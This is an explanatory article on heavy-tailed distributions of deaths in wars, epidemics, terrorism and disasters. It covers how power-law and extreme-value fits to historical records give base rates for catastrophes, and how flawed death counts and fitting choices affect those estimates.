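# Heavy-tailed death tolls of wars, pandemics and disasters as base rates for catastrophe

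## What a heavy tail is and how it gives a base rate

Most wars, epidemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters kill few people compared with the worst of their kind, and a handful of the worst account for most of the deaths. Statisticians describe this pattern with heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large events are rare but still likely enough to matter. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson applied this approach to war in the 1940s, and researchers have since extended it to other kinds of disaster.

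Counting past events is a poor way to estimate the chance of one that would kill far more people than any in living memory, because few or none are on record. Pasquale Cirillo, in his passage on war in *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, asks how likely a third world war is within 20 years. An event that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero, but few people would accept zero as its chance over the next century. Smaller events are more common, so they can be used to measure how fast frequency falls as size rises. A curve fitted to them gives an estimate for sizes that nobody has yet seen.

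The severity of an event here means the number of deaths it causes. Frequency is how often events occur. The exceedance probability, P(X > x), is the chance that an event, once it happens, causes more than x deaths. The return period is the average time between events of at least a given severity. A base rate is how often events of a given kind and severity have happened, used as a starting estimate of how often they will happen. Knowledge about the present can then raise or lower that estimate.

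*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Recorded battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. A quarter of the wars killed at least 26,625 people in battle, so the exceedance probability at that size is about 0.25, and the return period is four times 1.91 years, or between seven and eight years. These estimates can be made by counting, because the record contains two dozen wars at least that large. Estimates for much larger wars require a fitted curve, because the record contains only one or two such wars, or none.

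### Thin tails and heavy tails

Human height has a thin tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The average height is therefore a good guide to anyone's height. City populations vary far more. The largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

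*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates a heavy tail by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law (a kind of heavy tail, defined below) with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 cm tall. No single exponent reproduces all of these counts, so they are best treated as illustrative. Clauset later added the detail that matters most for death tolls, which is that someone walking past these people in random order would see long runs of very short ones and then meet a giant whose height alone shifted the average of everyone seen so far.

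Using the wrong kind of curve can cause large errors. Clauset and colleagues took the 600 largest American cities in the 2000 census, whose average population was 165,719, and fitted a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with thin tails. Under that curve, the largest city should be about the size of Indianapolis, which had 781,870 people. New York had 8,008,278, about ten times as many.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, object to comparing epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, because deaths from such accidents are thin-tailed and deaths from epidemics are not. A quiet year for epidemics is a far worse guide to the next year than a typical year for road deaths is.

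A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Most heavy-tailed distributions in practical use also belong to a narrower class. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) defines this class as the distributions for which the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely as a single draw to exceed x, when x is very large. When two events from such a distribution produce an enormous total, it is usually because one of them was enormous, which is why a single war or plague can dominate a century's death toll. With thin tails, a very high total more often comes from two moderately high values.

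### The exponential, the lognormal and the power law

Analysts usually fit these curves only to events above a threshold size u. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, but many seem to follow one in the tail (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*).

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Its exceedance probability above the threshold u is P(X > x) = exp(−(x − u)/s), where s sets the scale. Each increase of a fixed number of deaths cuts the probability by the same factor, so large events soon become practically impossible.

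In a power law, P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a), so multiplying the size by a given number always cuts the probability by the same factor. For example, the probability falls by the same factor from ten thousand deaths to a hundred thousand as from one million to ten million. A smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail. Doubling the size halves the probability if a is 1, but leaves 71% of it if a is 0.5. Newman shows that the power law is the only distribution with the same shape at every scale, which makes it convenient for extrapolation.

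A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows the bell curve. Its tail is heavy because it falls more slowly than any exponential. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) notes that the tail grows heavier as σ, the spread of the logarithm, increases. But each doubling of the size cuts the probability of exceeding it by a larger factor than the doubling before, so the tail eventually falls below that of any power law.

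An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths, and suppose all three curves agree that one event in ten above it kills more than 10,000. They then give these chances for larger events:

| Curve | More than 10,000 deaths | More than 100,000 | More than 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 billion | practically zero |
| Lognormal (median 1,000, σ = 1.4, cut off below the threshold) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1.2 million |
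| Power law (a = 1) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

A moderate amount of data would rule out the exponential. Telling a lognormal from a power law is much harder, because the two can look very similar over a limited range, as *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) explains. All the available data may well fall within that range.

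### When the mean and the variance exist

The tail exponent a also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Suppose the possible sizes are divided into tenfold bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and 10,000 to 100,000. Events in each band are about ten times larger and 10^a times rarer than those in the band below, so the band's contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 10^(1 − a). If a is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean of a·u/(a − 1), where u is the threshold. With a = 1.4, the mean is 3.5 times the threshold. If a is exactly 1, every band contributes the same amount, and if a is below 1, larger bands contribute more than smaller ones. In both cases the sum grows without limit, so the distribution has no finite mean.

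The variance, which measures spread around the mean, depends on squared sizes. Each band contributes 10^(2 − a) times as much to it as the band before, so the variance is finite only if a is above 2. Newman gives the general rule that a power law's m-th moment, the average of the m-th power of the quantity, is finite only when m is smaller than a. Exponential and lognormal curves have finite moments of every order, which is one reason researchers argue so much over whether to use a lognormal or a power law.

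Even when a distribution has an infinite mean, any actual list of events has a finite average. As Newman explains, that average can differ hugely from one sample to the next, so it is a poor guide to future losses. No war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, treat the infinite mean of their war data as only apparent.

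### Three ways of writing the exponent

Published exponents are easy to misread because different papers use different numbers to describe the same tail. The tail exponent a comes from the exceedance probability, which is the chance of a size above x. Many papers on conflict instead report α, the exponent of the probability density, which describes how likely sizes close to x are. The density is the steepness of the exceedance curve, which for x^(−a) is proportional to x^(−(a + 1)), so α equals a + 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, uses a shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/a for a heavy power-law tail.

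| Symbol | Definition | Conversion | No finite mean if | No finite variance if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, tail exponent | P(X > x) ∝ x^(−a) | – | a ≤ 1 | a ≤ 2 |
| α, density exponent | density ∝ x^(−α) | a = α − 1 | α ≤ 2 | α ≤ 3 |
| ξ, shape parameter | P(X > x) ∝ x^(−1/ξ) | a = 1/ξ | ξ ≥ 1 | ξ ≥ 0.5 |

Three well-known estimates look like this after conversion:

| Estimate | As published | a | α | ξ |
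|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, Clauset | α = 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 1.89 |
| Armed conflicts since 1 AD, Cirillo and Taleb | ξ ≈ 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Terrorist attacks, Clauset and Woodard | α = 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.71 |

The two war estimates, 1.53 and 1.5, are nearly equal but measure different quantities. Both imply that the fitted curve has no finite mean. The curve for terrorism has a finite mean but no finite variance.

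An exponent "below 2" therefore needs checking against the paper's definitions. If it is a density exponent, the mean is infinite. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses the same letter α for the exponent of the exceedance probability, and there a value between 1 and 2 leaves the mean finite. Cirillo and Taleb plot a power law with α = 1.5 as an example of a finite mean, whereas Clauset's α of 1.53 implies an infinite one. A ξ below 2 doesn't determine whether the mean is finite, and larger values of ξ mean heavier tails, the opposite of α. Clauset and Woodard remark that a density exponent below 2 gives infinite variance. That is true, but the mean is also infinite there, and the variance is already infinite at an exponent of 3.

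Terms vary between papers, as symbols do. *Forecasting* calls ξ the "tail exponent". Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, uses "fat-tailed" only for distributions that approach a power law far out in the tail. By that definition, every fat-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, are not fat-tailed.

### From a fitted tail to a forecast

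A tail curve describes how large an event is likely to be once it happens. A forecast also needs to know how often events happen. The standard assumption is that they follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate, so a long quiet spell doesn't change how likely the next event is. Richardson proposed this model for the onset of wars, and Clauset found that the gaps between onsets from 1823 to 2003 are statistically indistinguishable from what it predicts.

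Let λ be the average number of events per year above the threshold. A fraction P(X > x) of them will exceed x, so events larger than x arrive at a rate of λ·P(X > x) per year. Over T years the expected number is λ·T·P(X > x), and the chance that a Poisson process produces none is the exponential of minus that number. Hence:

chance of at least one event above x in T years = 1 − exp(−λ·T·P(X > x))

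The return period is 1/(λ·P(X > x)). Clauset and Woodard derive the same result differently. If each of n events has a small chance q of exceeding x, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is close to 1 − exp(−nq).

In an example with invented round numbers, one event every two years on average kills more than 10,000 people, so λ = 0.5, and the tail exponent is 1. Ten million deaths is 1,000 times the threshold, so P(X > x) = 1/1,000. Events that kill more than 10 million people therefore have a yearly rate of 0.0005 and a return period of 2,000 years. The expected number over 100 years is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%.

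These estimates depend heavily on the exponent. With a = 0.5 and all else unchanged, the return period falls to about 63 years and the chance over a century rises to 79%. With a = 1.5, the return period is about 63,000 years and the chance is 0.16%. Doubling λ, by contrast, roughly doubles a small chance. Most of the statistical effort therefore goes into estimating the tail, where the data are scarcest.

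A return period is the average time between events, so actual gaps vary. If events arrive as a Poisson process, the chance of at least one within a single return period is 63%. Real gaps can be more irregular than a Poisson process predicts. For conflicts with at least 5 million casualties, Cirillo and Taleb calculate an average gap of 93 years over two millennia, with a mean absolute deviation of 114 years, compared with about 68 for a Poisson process with the same average. Missing events in the older records could explain some of the excess, and Cirillo and Taleb find that large wars of the last 500 years do look like Poisson arrivals.

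Independence is also doubtful for conflicts between the same two states. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* examines the gaps between such conflicts from 1816 to 2014 and finds that they follow a power law, with more very long gaps than a Poisson process would produce. This need not contradict Clauset's result, because many separate irregular sequences tend to resemble Poisson arrivals when pooled. But it means a worldwide rate should not be applied to one pair of rivals.

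The assumption that the rate of events and the distribution of their sizes stay constant (that the process is stationary) is probably riskier. Clauset and Woodard consider it unlikely to hold over the long term for terrorism, because technology, population and geopolitics change. They also point out that the record contains only the attacks that went ahead despite whatever prevention was in place. A base rate drawn from it therefore applies only if prevention stays roughly as good, and would be too low if prevention lapsed.

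## How the dead are counted in historical records

The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in the data that Clauset uses, which cover only soldiers, and 73 million in the data that Cirillo and Taleb use, which include civilians. Every estimate of a tail depends on choices like this by the people who compiled the list of events.

### The main datasets

The Correlates of War project is the usual source for wars between states. According to Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, it counts combatants who died in the fighting, or later from wounds or from disease caught in the war zone. Clauset's 95 wars come from its interstate list. He left out civil wars, which are about three times as numerous, because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. Both sides in an interstate war must be recognized states. Until 1919 that required diplomatic recognition by France and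 Britain, according to Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths*, so the list omits wars fought by many African and Asian polities.

Cirillo and Taleb drew their 565 conflicts from encyclopedias, earlier compilations and websites. They also included mass killings under Stalin and Mao, to match previous work. They set a high minimum size because historians are more likely to have recorded large conflicts and to have left several accounts of them.

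Two Scandinavian series together cover the period since 1945. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counts soldiers and civilians killed in combat up to 2008 and plans no further updates. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) publishes a similar series from 1989 onward. Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) joins the two at 1989, so the method of counting changes as the Cold War is ending.

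| Dataset | Period | Smallest event included | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, interstate wars | 1823–2003 in Clauset's analysis | 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months | Combatants, including deaths from wounds and disease |
| Cirillo and Taleb | AD 1–2015 | 3,000 deaths | Soldiers and civilians, with famine and disease in some cases |
| PRIO | 1946–2008 | 25 deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians killed in combat |
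| UCDP, battle-related deaths | 1989–2025 | 25 deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians killed in combat |

The size of a typical war in a dataset depends on the minimum death toll required for inclusion. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for interstate wars in Correlates of War and 684 for civil wars in the PRIO data. More than half of PRIO's civil wars are therefore too small to qualify for Correlates of War.

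For terrorism, Clauset and Woodard used a database from the RAND Corporation and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (RAND-MIPT). It lists 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 but omits domestic attacks before 1998. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland covers domestic and international attacks from 1970 onward. It has a gap in 1993 because its compilers lost most of that year's records.

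Lists of epidemics are shorter and reach further back. Cirillo and Taleb's 2020 study of contagious diseases uses 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, the earliest in 429 BC. *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)*, by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), covers the last five centuries. The standard source for disasters is EM-DAT, which goes back to 1900 and is maintained by a research center at the University of Louvain. EM-DAT includes disasters that kill at least 10 people, affect at least 100, or lead to a state of emergency or an appeal for international aid, so many entries have few deaths or none.

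### Battle deaths and all deaths

An error that multiplies every death toll by the same factor leaves the tail exponent a unchanged, because a power law has the same shape at every scale. The exponent changes when that factor varies with the size of the event. If records exaggerate large events by a larger factor than small ones, the death tolls look too spread out and the fitted tail is too heavy.

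Counting only battle deaths may have little effect on the exponent, but forecasts based on that count leave out all other deaths. In the Second World War, total deaths were 4.4 times battle deaths. If that ratio held for every war, then with Clauset's exponent of 0.53, the chance that a war exceeds a given size would be about 2.2 times higher for total deaths than for battle deaths. If civilians instead make up a larger share of the dead in the largest wars, counting only battle deaths also makes the tail look too thin.

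The definition of a war death also varies within datasets. Cirillo and Taleb note that the toll for the siege of Jerusalem includes deaths from famine, while the tolls for some other wars include only soldiers. Correlates of War counted civilians in civil wars until a revision in 1997.

Some recorded battle deaths are converted from casualty figures, which combine the dead and the wounded. Sarkees describes a rule of three wounded for each death, based on nineteenth-century wars with 10 killed for every 35 wounded, of whom 10 to 15% later died. Those numbers give a ratio nearer two to one, which would raise the converted tolls by 20 to 36%. Modern medicine has the opposite effect, because more of the wounded now survive.

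### Conflicting estimates

Estimates of the death toll of the An Lushan rebellion in China (755–763) in Cirillo and Taleb's data are 8 million, 13 million and 36 million. Historians long inferred the toll from a drop in the population recorded by tax censuses, but part of that drop may reflect a shortage of officials to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think even the middle estimate could be ten times too high.

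Estimates often differ for recent wars too. Sarkees reports that one source may give two or three times as many deaths as another, partly because governments have reasons to hide their own losses or inflate the enemy's. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) note in *The underreported death toll of wars* that published estimates of deaths under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia range from 75,000 to 2.2 million.

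Errors in death tolls that are as likely to be high as low barely change the exponent of a true power law. But they add spread, which can make a lognormal tail look heavier than it is. Exaggerating only the tolls of the largest ancient wars would make any tail look heavier.

When UCDP's death counts are wrong, they are mostly too low. When several figures are equally credible, its coders take the lowest. United Nations University's *Intrastate based armed conflicts* suggests that this partly explains why UCDP recorded 15,000 battle deaths in Syria in 2012, when research for the UN human rights office gave a much higher figure. UCDP also publishes low and high estimates, but these are not confidence bounds. For 76% of its event records, the low, best and high figures are identical because only one trusted source gave a number.

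Vesco and colleagues tried to measure the undercount by giving 13 UCDP coders recorded tolls and asking how likely various true tolls were. On average, the coders' answers implied that the true toll is about double for an event recorded with one death and about 30% higher for one recorded with 100. The gap closes at around 23,000 deaths, and above that the records slightly overstate the toll. This makes the recorded tail a little too heavy, at least for single events.

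Whole wars are harder to correct, because the error depends on whether the deaths came from many small events or a few large ones. Syria's deaths in 2020–2022 came mostly from many small events, and the coders' answers imply a true total almost 60% above the recorded one. In Ethiopia, where a single record of 75,340 deaths made up much of the total, the corrected estimate is close to the recorded one but has a far wider range. These corrections are based on the beliefs of experienced coders and cover only reported events.

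### Missing events

Of the 565 conflicts in Cirillo and Taleb's dataset, 504 took place after 1500. That is about one a year, compared with one every 24 years between Boudicca's revolt in AD 60 and 1500. Cirillo and Taleb attribute the increase mainly to better records. Their dataset includes no wars among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, for example, and they suspect it has gaps for ancient Europe and sixteenth-century China.

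Historians are less likely to have overlooked a war that killed a million people than one that killed 5,000. When small wars are missing from the record, the average recorded war is larger, so the fitted tail is too heavy and the estimated rate of wars is too low. These two errors largely cancel for sizes the record covers well, but not for larger wars, where the forecast depends on extending a curve with the wrong slope. The main remedy is to fit the curve only above a high threshold. Cirillo and Taleb use the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. When they use only conflicts since 1500, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.71, so the tail is slightly thinner, as one would expect if small early wars are missing, though the difference is well within the statistical error.

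Modern records also miss events. Vesco and colleagues cite a study by the political scientist Nils Weidmann, who found that international news reported only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. Coverage and estimation methods also change over time. *First Things First* (Gohdes and Price 2013) describes how PRIO's data combine convenience samples, statistical estimates and historical narratives. A rise or fall in recorded deaths can therefore come from a change of source.

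### Merged and split wars

Historians use the label "Mongol invasions" for many campaigns over two centuries, and the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453) is a similar case. Cirillo and Taleb call these "named" conflicts. Counting each as one event replaces several medium-sized wars with a single enormous one, which makes the tail heavier and lowers the rate of wars in the data. Such labels are more common for antiquity and the Middle Ages, so they also make the distant past look more violent.

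Researchers could split long conflicts into events of at most 25 years, though Cirillo and Taleb concede that this cutoff is arbitrary, and 17 years would be no harder to defend. With a 25-year cutoff, China's Three Kingdoms wars, with 38 million deaths between 220 and 280, would become three events of about 13 million deaths each if the deaths were spread evenly. The dates of this conflict are also unsettled, since Cirillo and Taleb's paper gives its start as 220 in one place and 184 in another.

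Correlates of War has strict rules that tend to split wars. A truce of more than a year ends a war, as do twelve months with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, and later fighting counts as a new war. A war also changes category when a different party takes over most of the fighting, so the dataset can record the end of a civil war and the start of an interstate war while the fighting continues. Splitting produces more and smaller events, which usually makes the tail look thinner. Start dates can also cut off part of a war. PRIO's toll of over a million deaths for the Chinese civil war begins in 1946, when the war was already well under way.

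### Rounded figures

When a news report gives no number, coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) use a conversion list, on which "many" deaths become 3 and "dozens" become 24. Conventions like this make recorded death tolls cluster at a few values. The clustering has little effect on the slope of a tail that spans several powers of ten, but it can make a statistical test reject a smooth curve that is otherwise correct.

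For many conflicts, PRIO's yearly toll is the total for a period divided by its number of years. Clauset and colleagues found that the toll did not change in 44% of year-to-year comparisons within civil wars, and they think this averaging explains much of that 44%. Averaging hides the worst years, so it thins the tail of deaths per year but does not change the totals for whole wars.

### Resampling uncertain death tolls

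Cirillo and Taleb tested how much these problems matter by treating each death toll as a range. For every conflict, they drew a toll uniformly at random between the lowest and highest available estimates, then fitted the tail again. The shape parameter ξ, about 1.5 in their main fit, changed only in the smaller decimals. This is plausible because an error by a factor of two or four is small compared with the range of tolls, which run from 25,000 to 73 million.

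Two further tests for missing conflicts used 100,000 artificial samples each. The first randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. The fitted curve has no finite mean when ξ is 1 or higher, and ξ stayed well above 1 in more than 99% of samples. It fell below 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the deadliest, such as the two world wars. The second test was a bootstrap, which draws each sample at random from the original list with repeats allowed, and so leaves out about 37% of the conflicts on average. ξ was 1 or lower in fewer than 0.5% of these samples.

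Independent errors in the tolls are therefore unlikely to explain the very heavy tail. The tests are less informative about errors in the same direction. Ancient chroniclers may all have exaggerated, and the range for An Lushan goes no lower than 8 million, although Cirillo and Taleb consider a toll near 1.3 million conceivable. Removing conflicts at random doesn't reproduce the gaps in a record that is missing mainly small, early wars. Varying the toll of the Mongol invasions also doesn't show what would happen if they were counted as twenty separate wars.

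### Scaling by world population

The world had about 240 million people at the time of the An Lushan rebellion and 7.2 billion in 2015. Some researchers, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), therefore compare wars by the share of humanity they killed. Cirillo and Taleb report both versions of their data. To scale a war, they multiply its toll by the world population of 2015 and divide by the population at the time. Applied to the estimates in their data, the formula gives:

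| War and estimate | Recorded deaths | Share of world population | Scaled to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Lushan, low | 8 million | 3.3% | 240 million |
| An Lushan, middle | 13 million | 5.4% | 389 million |
| An Lushan, high | 36 million | 15% | 1.08 billion |
| Second World War, middle | 73 million | 3.2% | 228 million |

On the middle estimates, the Second World War killed 5.6 times as many people as the An Lushan rebellion, but after scaling the rebellion is 1.7 times as large. Scaling also makes huge wars look more frequent, reducing the average gap between conflicts with at least 5 million deaths from 93 years to 35. The exponent barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.63, so scaling mainly affects which wars count as the largest and when they happened, which matters a great deal for the debate over whether war has declined.

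The argument for scaling death tolls by population is that it measures the risk to each person. If the middle estimates are right, someone alive in 755 was more likely to die in the An Lushan rebellion than someone alive in 1939 was to die in the Second World War. The psychologist Robert Epstein, whom Cirillo and Taleb quote with approval, asks why anyone should be satisfied with a relative decrease, since the number of dead can rise while the rate falls if the population is growing.

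Clauset objects to dividing by world population on different grounds. The method assumes that every person adds equally to violence everywhere, so doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally worse. He finds little evidence that wars grow this way. Because population has risen so fast in the last 200 years, scaling by it would nearly always make war appear to decline, even if the number and absolute sizes of wars had stayed the same. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states creates a similar illusion. If the number of states grows from 50 to 200, the number of pairs grows from 1,225 to 19,900, so a constant number of wars would appear to fall sixteenfold.

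Clauset accepts that population plays some part in the size of wars and that per-person death rates have other uses. His objection to scaling death tolls by population is strongest when the scaled tolls are used to model how wars arise, and it doesn't apply to calculating personal risk. Unscaled deaths require fewer assumptions when forecasting how many people a future war might kill.

Scaling death tolls to modern population also gives more weight to the weakest records. A war in AD 60 that killed 4,000 people counts as about 148,000 deaths, just above the threshold of 145,000 that Cirillo and Taleb use for scaled data. They report that a threshold of 50,000 also gives a satisfactory fit. A war that year with 1,400 deaths would meet this lower threshold, but their list leaves out every conflict with fewer than 3,000.

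## How a tail is fitted to few and uncertain records

To fit a tail to a list of death tolls, researchers have to decide where the tail begins, estimate how fast it falls, and check whether the chosen kind of curve suits the data. With only a few dozen large events, they can err at each step, and forecasting the very largest events magnifies those errors. Most studies either fit a power law or use extreme value theory to fit a slightly more flexible curve.

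### Estimating the exponent

Clauset and colleagues set out the power-law procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Suppose for now that the threshold u is known. They choose the exponent under which the recorded tolls would have been most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. For a power law it has a simple formula:

a = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

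For n events above the threshold, with tolls x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is 1 divided by the average natural logarithm of the ratio of toll to threshold. Its reciprocal is the Hill estimator of ξ.

Clauset estimated an exponent of 0.53 from the 51 interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Because the formula uses logarithms, no single toll affects the estimate much. Replacing the Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths with its 73 million total deaths would lower the exponent only from 0.530 to 0.522.

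An older method plots the data on logarithmic axes, where a power law forms a straight line, and reads the exponent from the slope. Clauset and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with a = 1.5. A line fitted to a histogram with equal-width bins gave 0.39, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50. Ordinary line fitting gives every point equal weight, although the points for the largest sizes depend on only one or two events each. It also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which isn't true of errors in the logarithms of small counts.

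A line fitted to the exceedance probabilities did better, giving 1.48 or 1.49. But neighboring points on that plot share most of their events, so the usual formula greatly understates the error. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also found that line fitting tends to give wrong exponents on simulated data. A roughly straight plot is weak evidence of a power law, because 100 draws from a lognormal or even an exponential distribution can produce one too.

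### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low biases the exponent by including smaller events that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high discards usable events and makes the estimate noisy. Clauset and his coauthors try each recorded toll as the threshold and fit an exponent to the events above it. For each fit, they compare the share of these events below each size with the share the fitted curve predicts. The largest gap between the two is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and they keep the threshold that makes it smallest. For the 95 interstate wars, this gives a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths.

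The method requires no judgment from the analyst, but it often discards useful data. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, studied artificial data that follow a power law throughout, so the best choice is to keep all of them. In large samples, the method discarded more than a quarter of the data about one time in four, and more than half about one time in twelve. In samples of 100, the typical error in the exponent was 33% larger than it would have been with all the data. Confidence intervals calculated as if the threshold were known in advance were also too narrow, missing the true exponent more than 8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

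Clauset and colleagues give a rule of thumb that about 50 events are enough to estimate the exponent once the threshold is known. In a test they had deliberately made difficult, they needed about 1,000 events in the tail to locate the threshold well. The interstate wars meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

*Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for these fits, points out that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is insensitive to differences at the far end of the tail. Forecasts of catastrophe most need a good fit there. The Anderson–Darling distance gives the far end more weight, but using it can exclude so much data that too little remains for a good fit.

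### Testing the power law

Any list of death tolls yields an exponent, whether or not it follows a power law. To test the fit, Clauset and his coauthors generate thousands of artificial lists that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. They then fit a power law to each list, choosing a new threshold each time. The p-value is the share of artificial lists that lie farther from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs. They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. For interstate wars, Clauset found a p-value of 0.78, so most of the artificial lists fit a power law less closely than the wars do, even though they were generated from one.

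This result means that the data give no reason to reject a power law, not that there is a 78% chance that war sizes follow one. Small samples rarely give a reason to reject it. In tests by Clauset and colleagues, artificial samples of up to about 100 values from a lognormal or an exponential distribution also passed as power laws on average.

Their results for 24 real datasets, from book sales to solar flares, fit this pattern. They rejected the power law for seven datasets, all with at least 300 observations in the tail, and for none of the nine with fewer. They rejected it for California earthquakes, which had more than 11,000 observations in the tail, because the largest earthquakes are rarer than a pure power law predicts. A similar shortfall of the largest wars would matter a great deal for forecasts, but 51 wars are probably too few to reveal it.

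The last step compares the power law with other curves. A curve's likelihood is the product of the probability densities it gives to the recorded tolls, and the curve with the higher likelihood fits better. The difference may be due to chance, so the analyst compares the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods with how much it would vary from sample to sample. A small p-value in this test means that the better fit is probably not due to chance, whereas in the simulation test it counts against the power law.

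Clauset and his coauthors applied both tests to 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. The power law passed the first test and fitted clearly better than the exponential in the second. The lognormal fitted very slightly better than the power law, but the difference is no evidence for either (p = 0.46). Of the 24 datasets they tested, only word frequencies in *Moby Dick* convincingly supported the power law over every alternative.

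### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory starts from a theorem, which James Pickands and, separately, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved in the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, whatever the smaller events look like. The result resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve. The family is called the generalized Pareto distribution. Under it, the chance that an event above the threshold u exceeds it by more than w is:

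P(X − u > w | X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the curve. If the shape parameter ξ is positive, the curve approaches a power law with a = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches 0, the curve becomes exponential, and if ξ is negative, event size has an upper limit. A pure power law is the special case σ = ξu. With any other positive σ, the curve approaches a power law gradually, so it can also fit moderately large events that a pure power law would fit badly.

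Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.50 and σ at 90,620 for the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. The standard error of ξ, which is the typical variation in the estimate between samples, was 0.12. Since ξ is four standard errors above 1, chance variation alone is unlikely to explain the fitted curve's infinite mean. The scale σ is 2.4 times as large as a pure power law would require. The curve predicts that 15% of the conflicts, or about 50, killed more than a million people. In their data, conflicts that large are 34 years apart on average, which implies a total of 50 to 60, so the curve fits this part of the record fairly well.

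The generalized Pareto distribution's extra flexibility makes its estimate of ξ less precise. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026), a review of more than 40 methods, gives formulas for the variance of both estimators. With n events above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for the generalized Pareto distribution and ξ/√n for the Hill estimator. For the 51 interstate wars, where ξ is 1.89, the standard errors are about 0.40 and 0.26.

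The Hill estimate varies less because it assumes the tail is already an exact power law at the threshold. It also gives a positive ξ for any data, including thin-tailed data, so it can't show that a tail is heavy. Adding the same number to every toll also changes the estimate. As Belzile and Davison lowered the threshold for daily rainfall in Padua, the Hill method predicted ever larger extremes, while predictions from the generalized Pareto distribution stayed roughly constant.

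The theorem describes what happens as the threshold becomes very high, but it doesn't establish whether 25,000 deaths is high enough. If the curve fits above one threshold, it also fits above any higher one with the same ξ, and only σ changes. Analysts can therefore partly check a threshold by refitting the curve at a series of thresholds and looking for a range over which ξ stays level. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least 20 or so events, and they warn that analysts often ignore the uncertainty that the choice of threshold adds.

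### What the diagnostic plots can show

Cirillo and Taleb also examined their data with several plots. Such plots are quick to draw but easy to read too much into. A mean excess plot shows, for each threshold, the average amount by which larger events exceed it. This average is constant for an exponential distribution and rises linearly with slope ξ/(1 − ξ) for a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ between 0 and 1.

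The plot for wars rises steeply, which is good evidence that the tail is heavier than exponential. But the plot can't be used to estimate ξ, because at ξ = 1.5 the true average excess is infinite and the slope formula doesn't apply. The plot shows finite, rising values only because any finite list has a finite average. A lognormal also produces a rising plot, and its slight curvature is hard to see when the last few points depend on a handful of events.

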